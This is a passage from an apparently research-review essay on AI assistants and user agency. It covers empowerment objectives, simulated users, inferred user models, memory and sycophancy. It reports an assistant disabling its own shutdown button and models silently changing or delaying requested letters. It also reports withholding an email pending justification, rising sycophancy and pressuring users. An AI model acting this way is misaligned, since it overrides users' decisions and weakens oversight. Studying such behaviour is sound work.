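Ignoring a person's goal is also inefficient when the goal is obvious. In Du and colleagues' grid, the person needed 4.8 steps with the empowering assistant and 2.6 with one that could infer her goal from a short, correct list. They accept that empowerment is not the best method in such cases and suggest combining it with goal inference. Heitzig and Potham describe one way to do this, weighting each possible goal by how likely the person is to have it. With equal weights, the assistant only empowers her. As the weights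 concentrate on one goal, it behaves more like the machine in an assistance game, and it could then also be confidently wrong about what she wants.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Suppose the nurse's assistant books the most flexible shifts on the ward as soon as the rota opens. She has more choice over her week, and her colleagues have less. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how often this kind of thing happens in small simulated worlds, where an assistant moved boxes for one person, the user, while a bystander pursued goals of their own. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's actions had less influence on later states than they would have with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 randomly generated layouts:

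| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, assistant maximises user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered, assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an empowering assistant that couldn't pull boxes back ended up standing on the bystander's goal. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go into that corner.

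Inferring the user's goal did more harm than empowerment in every row, and significantly more in the last two, so the problem is not unique to empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowering assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze them. However, the simulated people never adapted to the assistant or complained, whereas the nurse's colleagues would.

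One remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, maximising the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The sum can also rise while empowerment becomes very unequal. If two nurses each have 1 bit of empowerment, reducing one to 0 and raising the other to 10 increases the total from 2 to 10.

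Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's power in a way that protects whoever has least:

group power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power of each person)

With ξ = 1, two nurses with 1 bit each have a group power of 0. If one nurse drops to 0 bits and the other rises to 10, group power falls slightly below 0, and no gain for the second nurse could make up for the first one's loss. With ξ = 2, even gains by three others could not make up for one person losing their last bit. The developer chooses ξ and whom to count. An assistant that works for one nurse may know very little about what her colleagues could otherwise have done.

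### Which parts of user agency it covers

Empowerment mainly measures how much say a person has over the task. If an assistant sends the nurse's application without asking, she loses the chance to withdraw it beforehand, and the measure reflects that loss. It is worse at measuring whether a person understands their options, as the example of the locked door with the unknown code shows. Heitzig and Potham's version does better here because it estimates what the person would manage to do with the knowledge they have.

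The measure leaves her some room to change her goals, because it values outcomes she doesn't currently want. But it doesn't measure whether her goals are her own. If an assistant talks her into wanting the manager's job, she can still reach everything she could reach before, so her empowerment is unchanged. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, instead defines disempowerment partly by whether someone acts on distorted beliefs or on values that aren't authentically theirs. Heitzig and Potham expect that their assistant might give people false beliefs about one another when this helps them reach their goals, and suggest a penalty to discourage it.

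An assistant that doesn't infer a user's goals still needs a model of what she is likely to do, though defenders can say it has less to get wrong about her. Ellis and colleagues' assistant learns which code is predictable. A programmer with unusual habits can reject its suggestions but can't inspect or correct the expectations behind them.

Empowerment also includes whatever the nurse can do with the assistant's help. The measure would be high even if she could apply for any job in the country while the assistant was running and for none without it. This gives the assistant a reason to protect itself. In Heitzig and Potham's model, it usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently reduce what they can do. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even against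 the people it serves. It would then have a reason to teach the nurse to write applications herself.

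## Whether simulated users can stand in for people

Developers trained CollabLLM and Ampersand on conversations with simulated users, and much of the evidence for other methods also comes from simulations. That evidence is of little use if a language model playing the nurse behaves quite differently from a real nurse.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can be faithful. Communicative fidelity means it talks like a person, and decision fidelity means it makes the choices people make. A simulated nurse who writes in tired fragments, misspells the name of her ward and accepts every suggestion has only communicative fidelity. Another might write stiff, complete sentences but turn down as many suggestions as real nurses do. An assistant would learn more from the second nurse about when to stop pressing a suggestion.

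### The same tasks with people and with simulators

Most comparisons look at how simulators talk. A common setting is τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer. It has 165 tasks, 115 in retail and 50 for an airline (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026). The agent succeeds if the database ends in exactly the correct state and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires.

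Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, put people in the customer's place. The team, at Carnegie Mellon University, had 451 participants role-play the 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators that dealt with the same agent. GPT-4o's messages differed from people's in several ways:

| Share of the customer's messages that... | People | GPT-4o |
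|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change approach ("on second thought...") | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave these details in full sentences, confirmed the order and thanked the agent. It needed three turns, compared with eight for the person.

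The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", because the simulated customers volunteer information and rarely push back. However, τ-bench's measure of success is questionable, because participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures.

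Simulated users also tend to give inflated ratings. When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale, and its overall performance higher by 18% of the scale. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did. An assistant trained on such ratings would be rewarded for a pleasant manner that people didn't notice.

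These participants were also playing a role. Nobody in the study owned a faulty air purifier, and the instructions gave them their goals, so the comparison can't show whether a simulator gives up when a real customer would.

### What goes into the User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index:

index = (style + information + clarification + error reaction + outcomes + ratings) / 6

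Outcomes compares the agent's success rates with simulators and with people, and ratings compares their marks. The other four parts average scores like this one, calculated from how often some feature appears:

score = 100 × 2 × (smaller of the two rates) / (simulated rate + human rate)

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest on the index comparing simulated users with people, at 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another averaged 92.7. GPT-4o scored 71.2 overall but only 31.5 on style, so the overall score can hide a large failure. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gave it a score of 7 on that measure. It scored 48 on politeness.

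The index was in dispute by October 2026, and the way it is calculated leaves plenty of room for disagreement. The formula heavily penalises small gaps when a behaviour is rare. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, people showed emotion in 1.3% of messages, and a simulator that does so in 0.7% loses 30 points on that measure. People also put 32% of their words into their first two messages. A simulator that puts in 43% loses only 15 points, although this gap is far larger and probably makes the agent's job easier.

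The first four parts also rely on word lists and text patterns, and compare averages. If half of all customers were always polite and half never were, a simulator that was polite in half its messages would match their average exactly. The error-reaction part counts frustration anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and say the measure needs particular care.

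This matters for their test of whether a better prompt would help. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and get frustrated after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. More than half of that fall came from the error-reaction part, which they trust least. Still, the agent's success rates with the simulator also moved further from its success rates with people, and that comparison doesn't depend on word lists. So the prompt probably did make the simulator worse overall, though perhaps by less than the index indicates.

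### Customers who decide not to buy

To study decisions, Chen needed people with something at stake. The data are 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for an adult child. In 793 of them, the customer paid. The method goes as follows:

1. Take a real conversation and stop just before one of the customer's messages.
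2. Give a simulator everything said so far, together with the customer's profile, and have it write the next message.
3. Have another language model label both the real message and the simulated one on a scale from 0 (resisting) through exploring, engaging and considering to 4 (deciding to buy).
4. Compare the labels, separately for customers who later paid and those who didn't.

Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The share labelled as considering was 21.9% in the real messages and 40.1% in the simulated ones, while the share at the deciding stage was 4.3% in both. The simulator made customers who were losing interest seem to be still considering a purchase. For example, where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much it cost.

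The gap was widest just after the agent made a sales pitch, when 45.3% of real customers' messages showed them considering the offer, compared with 75.2% of simulated customers' messages. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. These are the average errors on the five-step scale, where a positive number means the simulated customer was too keen:

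| Simulator | Customers who later bought | Customers who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | +0.09 | +0.40 |
| Told it may disengage | −0.19 | +0.10 |

The instruction almost removed the error for people who left, but the simulator now showed too little interest when it played people who bought. The difference between the two groups barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that the simulator learned to act uninterested but did not learn which people it should do this for.

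That may ask too much of any simulator. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far, but one is about to say she's busy and leave, and the other is about to ask the price and buy. Because the transcripts are the same, even a perfect simulator would write the first reply on some runs and the second on others. On average, it would seem more interested than the parent who leaves and less interested than the one who buys. The bottom row shows this pattern. Buyers made up 28% of the customers, and with that weighting the instructed simulator's average error is about 0.02, which is practically zero. Permission to leave may therefore have fixed more than Chen says.

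This doesn't show that the instructed simulator is safe to train on. Chen reports the comparison after a pitch only for the simulator with the ordinary prompt, so it is unknown whether permission to leave also corrected the simulator's reaction to pressure. The method also uses only messages that customers sent, so it can't show how often a simulator would keep chatting after a real customer had gone silent. The data come from one service in one country and were labelled by a language model, although labelling by a model from a different company showed the same gap.

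### Why helpful models make poor stand-ins

Chen suspects the cause is post-training, which rewards a model for being responsive and moving a conversation along. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, people see strings such as "bloodshed" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to say whether each is an English word.

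The researchers gave models each transcript and measured how much probability they assigned to what the participant did next. They compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions of the same models after post-training. The base model predicted people better in almost every pairing. On average, post-training worsened predictions by 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family the effect of instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

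The damage was greatest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If so, a simulated student might price the two bets in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment consistently, though most real students didn't. An assistant that practised on such a student would never encounter a preference that changes with the question.

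Giving a model details such as the participant's age, education and nationality barely changed its predictions for individuals. This weakens the case for simulators that rely on personas, at least when they are meant to stand for particular people. But the experiments mostly involve fixed tasks rather than conversations with an assistant, so they can't show how much worse a post-trained model would be at playing the nurse.

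Post-training doesn't have to have this effect. After researchers fine-tuned a model called Centaur on earlier data of this kind, it got better at predicting people even in experiments it wasn't trained on, by 0.28 standard deviations.

### Simulators trained on real users

Training a model on what users write can make it a harder simulated user for assistants, but not necessarily a more realistic one. UserLM-8b, the model trained this way in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), phrases requests more indirectly than a prompted assistant does. When it played the user, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. But UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, well below GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues found that it sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. They think agents fail with such simulators because the simulators follow complicated instructions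 badly.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compare simulators by the quality of the assistants trained with them, rather than by how closely the simulators resemble real users. They trained copies of one small model by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulator, and had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with a role-playing model earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages 58.1% of the time.

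A benchmark built from real conversations gave the same ordering. On that benchmark, a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant, but a larger role-playing one didn't clearly help. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was greatest in creative writing and editing and disappeared in maths and coding, where the answer depends less on how the user behaves.

This is the most useful evidence in the area, because it measures what developers want a simulator for. It also shows why one index shouldn't decide whether a simulator can stand in for people, since the fine-tuned simulator was trained in much the same way as the low-scoring UserLM-8b. But role-playing simulators sometimes work. CollabLLM was trained with one and still did better with real people, perhaps because its simulated users were working towards a specific document.

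Companies are now building simulated people as products. In *Startups Target the Tricky Task of Making AI Seem More Human*, Renbarger (2026) reports that the startup Simile raised $100 million and spent seven months training a model on recorded conversations, business meetings and data from behavioural experiments. In November 2026, humans& reported that Persimmon Ultra, a version of the simulator behind Ampersand, scored 48% on the company's own multi-user Turing test. If the score is how often judges mistook simulated people for real ones, it is very close to the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

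Even then, it would mainly be a result about communicative fidelity. Suppose a judge sees one message from one of Chen's non-buyers, real or simulated, and notices only whether it shows resistance. The judge's best strategy is to call resisting messages real and all others simulated. Since 25.1% of the real messages and 13.5% of the simulated ones show resistance, the judge would be right 56% of the time. A simulator can therefore show about half as much resistance as people do and still keep the judge close to the 50% expected from guessing. A judge who read whole conversations would do better, but would still need to see many of them to notice that too few simulated customers had walked away.

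UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes an independent Turing test in which people often couldn't tell language models from humans. The models did much worse without a persona in the prompt. Yet in Psych-201, information about a person barely improved predictions of what that person would do. A persona can evidently help a model pass as human without making it much better at predicting what a particular person will do.

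### How an assistant could learn to push

Suppose the nurse's application is ready but she hasn't decided whether to send it. The assistant could ask whether she wants to send it or think it over. Or it could tell her that the deadline is close and that it will send the application at six unless she objects. In training, it earns 1 point when an application goes out and loses 1 when the user objects. These figures are invented:

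| | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Asks: applications sent | 50% | 50% |
| Asks: average score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Announces: users who object | 10% | 40% |
| Announces: average score | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Training makes announcing more common because it scores higher than asking with simulated users, even though asking would have scored higher with real users. This can happen simply because the simulated users go along with pressure too often, even if the assistant has no intention to manipulate anyone.

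Out of 100 real nurses, 40 now have to step in to keep a decision that was already theirs. The assistant sends applications for the other 60, although only 50 of the 100 would have sent one if asked, so at least ten applications go out that the nurse wouldn't have chosen to send. Some of those nurses may have been on shift and never seen the message. An undecided nurse may also take the deadline as a reason to want the job. Because so few simulated users objected, the assistant has had little practice at responding when someone tells it to stop.

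### What a convincing test would need

A good comparison starts by letting people behave as themselves. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) partly does this by giving participants the aims of each benchmark task but not the manner scripted for the simulator, such as being "a mysterious person". The participants still pursue someone else's aims, in chats of about five minutes.

Companies with a working product can compare simulated customers with their own records of real ones. In Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer*, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam proposes a "hang-up test" that uses records not used to build the simulator. It checks whether simulated customers leave, answer in fragments and push back as often as real ones. It also checks whether they react to the agent the same way and pick the same winner between two versions of it. The records have to include dropped calls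 and chats abandoned after one message. Tallam would also split the records by language, and has found no published comparison of simulated and real users for any Indian language.

Checking whether a simulator picks the same winners as people matters most for training, but it takes more than a few comparisons. A simulator that guessed at random would get all three of three pairs right one time in eight. The systems being compared also have to differ in the relevant behavior. If none of ten coding assistants pressures people, a simulator could rank all ten correctly and still prefer an assistant that does.

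An experiment combining Suh and colleagues' design with the real stakes in Chen's data would settle most of the dispute. Researchers would train assistants against several simulators, including some that reward pressing the user and some that resist it, then randomly assign the assistants to people writing their own applications. Over several weeks, they would record who refused a suggestion, who undid something the assistant had done and who stopped using it, and later ask whether people were glad of what they had sent. If the simulators that predicted those results also trained the assistants that people did best with, developers would have good reason to rely on those simulators for similar work.

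## What an assistant infers about its user, and who can correct it

Even if the simulated users in training are realistic, an assistant still has to learn about the actual person it works for. Suppose the nurse replaces "visionary leader" in a draft with the number of staff she has supervised, because the hospital can check a number. The assistant infers that she lacks confidence, and from then on it softens every letter it writes for her.

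People who want assistants to have richer user models would say this one knew too little, and that it might not have made the mistake if it had seen how firmly she writes to her colleagues. Others worry that an assistant with more information about her will rely on that information more, even when she asks for something else. Researchers have found some evidence for both views.

### Three places to hold an inference

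An assistant's inference about a user, such as "She lacks confidence", could be a written note that the assistant stores or an entry in a profile that software compiles by monitoring her computer use. It could also exist only as a pattern of numbers inside the network while the model processes her messages.

A note can come from the user's edits. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024), the assistant writes a draft and the user edits it. The system then infers what preference would explain the edits and uses it in later drafts, without changing the model's weights. The team's algorithm, CIPHER, beat the alternatives on two tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user, and the team left testing with people for later.

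The nurse might replace "visionary leader" because she lacks confidence or because she prefers facts. The edit fits both explanations about equally well, so the assistant shouldn't favour either on that evidence alone. A later draft might state that she cut falls on her ward by a third. If someone who lacks confidence would keep that claim 30% of the time, and someone who prefers facts would keep it 90% of the time, then her keeping it lowers the chance that she lacks confidence from 50% to 25%. But an assistant that has already stopped writing bold claims for her will never get this evidence.

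*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes software that learns about its user from whatever is on the screen. The software takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. One AI model describes the screenshot, and another writes statements about the user, each with a confidence score from 1 to 10. The software then looks up related earlier statements and revises them. In the paper's example, the statement that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing has a score of 6. After the user sends a recipe to a colleague during a meeting, the software infers that recipes regularly distract the user, with a score of 10.

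The researchers tried this on the last 200 emails of 18 people. The participants judged 76% of the sampled statements correct, including all those with the top score. One participant's profile included, with fairly high confidence, an interest that came from a phishing email.

The confidence scores did little or no better than giving every statement the same confidence, although Shaikh and colleagues describe them as well calibrated. They use the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and truth, so lower is better. A statement given a confidence of 0.9 has a squared gap of 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. The email profiles scored 0.17, compared with 0.18 for giving every statement 76%. When five people ran the software on their screens for five days, 79% of the statements were correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from giving every statement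 50%. Most of the error came from confidence that was too low, which is safer than confidence that is too high.

The team's assistant, Gumbo, uses this profile to decide when to interrupt. It applies Horvitz's expected-utility rule, using a language model to estimate the probability, drawbacks and benefits from the statements. A wrong statement can therefore lead it to suggest the wrong thing and to overestimate how welcome the suggestion will be.

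An inference inside the network isn't written down anywhere. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such inferences in an open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, using linear probes. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns the network's internal numbers into a probability:

P(user is female) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀

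The x's are the 5,120 numbers that represent the conversation in one layer of the network, and the w's are weights that the researchers fit to examples. The probability is 50% if s is 0 and 88% if s is 2.

The team trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on 13,900 conversations generated by language models. On generated conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. With 19 real people, accuracy for age, gender and education averaged 78% after six turns. Over all turns, the probes were right more often about men (70.4%) than about women (58.6%). The generated conversations were probably easier to classify because the researchers had prompted the models to reflect the user's traits in them.

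These patterns also affect the model's answers. Chen's team changed the patterns by activation steering, the method that Xuan and colleagues used to personalise a phone assistant. The model's answer originally included both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's inferred socioeconomic status to low, the answer was that there were no direct flights.

### What an assistant gains by knowing more

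The simplest argument for memory is that it saves people from repeating themselves. Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026), in *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, tested this with 100 simulated users, each with three preferences about how an assistant should work, such as putting the key takeaways at the end. In each of five subjects, every user worked through 20 problems, one per session. After each session, the assistant took notes on what it had learned about the user's preferences, and these notes were available to it in the next session.

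With memory, Llama 3.3 70B helped users solve 46.4% of the problems, compared with 41.8% without it. Users had to insist on a preference 1.96 times per session instead of 2.98. Some of this gain comes from the study's design, because the simulated users made no use of help that ignored their preferences, whereas a real person can learn something from an explanation she finds too long.

Bad notes can also make an assistant worse. Memory lowered the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 36.2% to 35.2%. The researchers then trained the model with a reward for notes that covered every preference the user had insisted on and invented nothing, and its success rate rose to 39.6%.

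They also had 19 people complete three sessions with memory and three without. On coding tasks, the median conversation fell from 8 turns to 6 with memory and rose from 8 to 10 without it. Participants said preferences the assistant remembered worked less well than ones they restated, and that memory helped less when they switched between writing, maths and coding. The researchers assigned the preferences and kept them the same throughout, so neither experiment shows what happens when a note is wrong or out of date.

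An assistant can also go looking for information about its user. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a model with an extra reward for each turn that improved a prediction of what type of user it was talking to:

reward for a turn = P(true type) after the turn − P(true type) before it

A separate language model makes the prediction. If a question raises the probability it assigns to the true type from 50% to 80%, the reward is 0.3, and if the next question reveals nothing, the reward is zero. Over a conversation, the rewards add up to the total improvement in the prediction, so prolonging the conversation doesn't by itself increase the total reward. When the researchers instead rewarded the accuracy of the prediction at every turn, conversations got longer.

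They tested this on an AI teacher and simulated students with two learning styles. An AI judge compared the curious teacher with one trained without the extra reward. It preferred the curious teacher's personalisation 75% of the time, but the overall quality of its conversations only 40% of the time. When the reward used the logarithm of the probability, the figures were 74% for personalisation and 57.5% for quality, so a teacher can learn about the student without making the conversation worse.

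Another version rewarded certainty about the student's type, whether or not the prediction was right. In one conversation, a student said they preferred stories, but the teacher kept insisting on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and think the teacher was trying to make the student look like one particular type. An assistant with the same reward could increase it by getting the nurse to answer hesitantly, which would make "lacks confidence" look more certain.

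Rewarding accuracy avoids this but requires knowing the true answer. The researchers knew it because they assigned each simulated student a learning style. Nobody has such a label for the nurse, so a developer training on real conversations might be able to reward only certainty.

### When the past overrules the present

Suppose the nurse now asks for a bold letter. An assistant with a note about her confidence could write it, question her request, or write a milder one. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested how models respond to a request that contradicts the earlier conversation. Six models each discussed a staffing decision for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. The executive then changed course. In some runs, the executive defended the removal for all ten rounds and then asked for an email offering Alex the job back.

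| Model | Wrote the requested text | Of those texts, number with changes nobody asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 | 9 |

Five of the models (all except Gemini) also received the same requests with no earlier conversation, 130 times in total, and wrote the text every time, so the history clearly affected their responses.

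It is less clear that the models were always wrong to resist. The executive gave no reason for the reversal, and a good colleague would probably ask for one. Claude usually asked, but it withheld the email until it got an explanation, when it could have asked and written the email anyway. The experiment also doesn't fully separate what a model had inferred about the executive from the position the model had argued for during the ten rounds. But in 46 of the 49 cases where a model stalled without refusing outright, it cited something specific to the user, mostly the executive's own earlier statements.

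Changing the text is harder to defend because the user may not notice. DeepSeek rarely withheld anything, but it often added apologies or self-blame to the letters offering Alex the job back. In a second scenario, a founder decided against taking a company public and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision, and in 36 the model wrote an email that paused or delayed the listing instead.

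Yang then measured how such a substitution affects people. In a fictional scenario, 360 participants backed a startup with $10,000, wrote a letter supporting it with an AI assistant, and later decided to withdraw the money. They asked the assistant for a cancellation letter, and its scripted replies differed between groups. One group of 60 received a letter that only suspended the investment, with nothing to mark the change, and 75% sent it. Only 11.7% of this group sent a letter that cancelled the investment, compared with 88.3% of those who received the letter they had asked for. The group with the altered letter didn't rate the assistant as any more likely to be trying to change their minds.

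Some of these people may have been happy with the suspension. Even among those who received the right letter, 43% said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it. But 11 of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter still said they wanted to cancel. Participants couldn't edit the letter themselves, which may have made the substitution more effective than it would be in ordinary use.

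When the assistant objected openly, every letter people sent was faithful to their instruction, but only 47% to 60% of people sent one. Even when it only asked politely whether they wanted to hear its view, just 61% sent a letter. So an assistant that checks every apparent change of mind would also hinder its users.

Sometimes a user wants an earlier instruction to override a later request. In one of the public user reports that Yang also collected, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The programmer had asked for this restriction, whereas the nurse never asked the assistant to steer her away from bold letters.

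An assistant can also use what it knows about someone to please them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from each of 38 students. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. This table shows the rate without any context, and how much it rose when the model received the student's chats or a memory profile that summarised them:

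| Model | No context | Rise with full chats | Rise with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 12 points | 45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 2 points | 33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | 4 points | 16 points |

GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the chats or the profiles. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with the chats but not significantly so with the profiles. Its sycophancy rate also rose by 15 points after conversations unrelated to the student, so a long context can increase sycophancy without revealing anything about the user.

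The summary had a surprisingly larger effect than the chats it came from. The researchers supplied it along with a prompt telling the model to personalise its answer, which may partly explain the difference. Commercial assistants with memory may well use similar instructions, and if so, the result is still relevant to them.

A more accurate user model doesn't solve this. When Jain and colleagues had models explain political topics, the explanations moved closer to a student's views only if the model had inferred those views correctly. An assistant that models the nurse accurately can flatter her more effectively, especially if training on people's approval has already made it prone to flattery.

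### Seeing, correcting and deleting an inference

The nurse may never have agreed to any of this. According to *Digital Voodoo Dolls* (2021), a basic difference between a user model and an account is that a user model does not require explicit consent. She may have agreed to let an assistant keep her conversations without realising that it would draw conclusions about her character from them. Jain's team mentions that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history, and that Meta's AI app uses activity on Facebook and Instagram. Someone may have been searching or posting for years before an assistant had a use for the data.

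Consent also weakens when users forget they are being observed, as two of the five people who ran Gumbo sometimes did. Other people whose information appeared on the screen hadn't agreed to be observed. For example, Gumbo inferred who one participant's roommate was and used their conversations to plan a move. The software has a filter meant to block information the user wouldn't expect it to record, but participants in the email study still flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy. One participant was surprised that the software named friends.

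What the nurse can do about "lacks confidence" depends on where it is:

| Where the inference is | How she could see it | How she could correct it | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored note | Read the notes, if the product shows them | Rewrite or delete the note | Old conversations, if the assistant still uses them |
| Profile from computer use | Read the list of statements, as in Gumbo | Edit, delete or add statements | The same behaviour on screen |
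| Network's internal state | Use a probe for that trait | Set the trait by hand, which steers the model | Her next message, once she removes the setting |

A settings page that lists saved notes covers only the first row, so an assistant may have inferred things about its user even if the list is empty. She can check by asking for the same letter several times in her account and several times while signed out. An engineering student in Yang's collection made a similar comparison. The assistant refused on safety grounds to help choose components for an aerospace project when the student was logged in, but gave detailed help in a signed-out session. A single comparison proves little, because replies to the same request vary anyway.

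A correction is more likely to last than a deletion. If the nurse deletes the note "lacks confidence" and later cuts another grand phrase, the assistant may write the same note again. A correction such as "she prefers claims that people can check" explains the edits that caused the mistake. Gumbo lets her make such a correction, but if she only complains about one of its suggestions, it treats her complaint as one more observation to weigh against the rest.

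People don't always want to see what an assistant has inferred about them. Gumbo inferred that one participant was unhappy at work and that another was struggling to fix bugs, and both participants marked the statements as correct. One person felt validated by a statement about stress, another found such statements judgmental, and a third would have preferred that statements about ability be hidden. Hiding them might be kinder, but then nobody would correct the wrong ones.

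Most of the 19 people in the dashboard study wanted to see what the assistant had inferred about them. The dashboard showed the four traits next to the chat, with a percentage for each, and users could fix a trait at a value they chose. They rated their wish to see this information at 6.1 out of 7, although five found it uncomfortable. One said of the user model, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

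The controls revealed things that users couldn't have learned from the answers alone. A man had been getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model was treating him as a woman. He also asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the model cut it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said it made her sad.

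The dashboard also shows why people will find it hard to contest what a network has inferred about them. Someone has to build a probe for each trait in advance, and nobody in this study built one for confidence. The builder also chooses the categories. Chen and colleagues dropped their non-binary category because the invented conversations mixed up gender identity and sexual orientation. With a closed model, only the company can offer such a display, because no one else has access to the network's internal numbers. Asking the assistant what it has inferred isn't a reliable substitute, since language models often give convincing but false explanations of their own answers. If the probe's reading doesn't match the model's behaviour, the nurse can't tell which one to correct.

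Correcting an inference can also mean revealing more information. One participant in the dashboard study said a poorer user might dislike having to set their own status to "low" to get suitable answers. To correct the note about her confidence, the nurse might have to explain why she distrusts grand language in job applications. She would keep more privacy if she could tell the assistant to stop using an inference without supplying the right one.

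## Whether learning from users' approval changes the users

The nurse will correct the note that she lacks confidence only if she disagrees with it. But if the assistant treats her as unsure of herself for long enough, she may come to believe that she is. The note would then be accurate, she would approve of the softened letters, and a developer who trains on her approval would conclude that the assistant understands her well.

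Training on approval treats a rating as a measure of what a person wants. Research on constructed preference suggests that even a neutral question can affect the answer. Training an assistant on the answers adds an incentive to influence them, because some answers earn it more reward than others.

### Whose preferences count

In ordinary reinforcement learning, one reward function scores everything the program does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function depend on the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects how she judges the assistant, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. In an assistance game, θ never changes. Here the assistant's actions can change it:

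P(next situation, next θ | situation, θ, action)

The same action can therefore be worth 5 to her on Monday and 1 on Thursday. Training requires a single total to maximise, so someone has to decide which day's preferences to use for scoring.

Suppose the nurse spends two evenings with the assistant, trying to choose between her present job and the manager's post. The assistant could compare the jobs fairly on both evenings. It could reassure her that whatever she is inclined to do is right, which she comes to enjoy. Or it could argue for the manager's post on the first evening and write the application on the second. Here are some invented scores for the two evenings:

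| Plan | By her preferences before | By her preferences during | By her preferences after |
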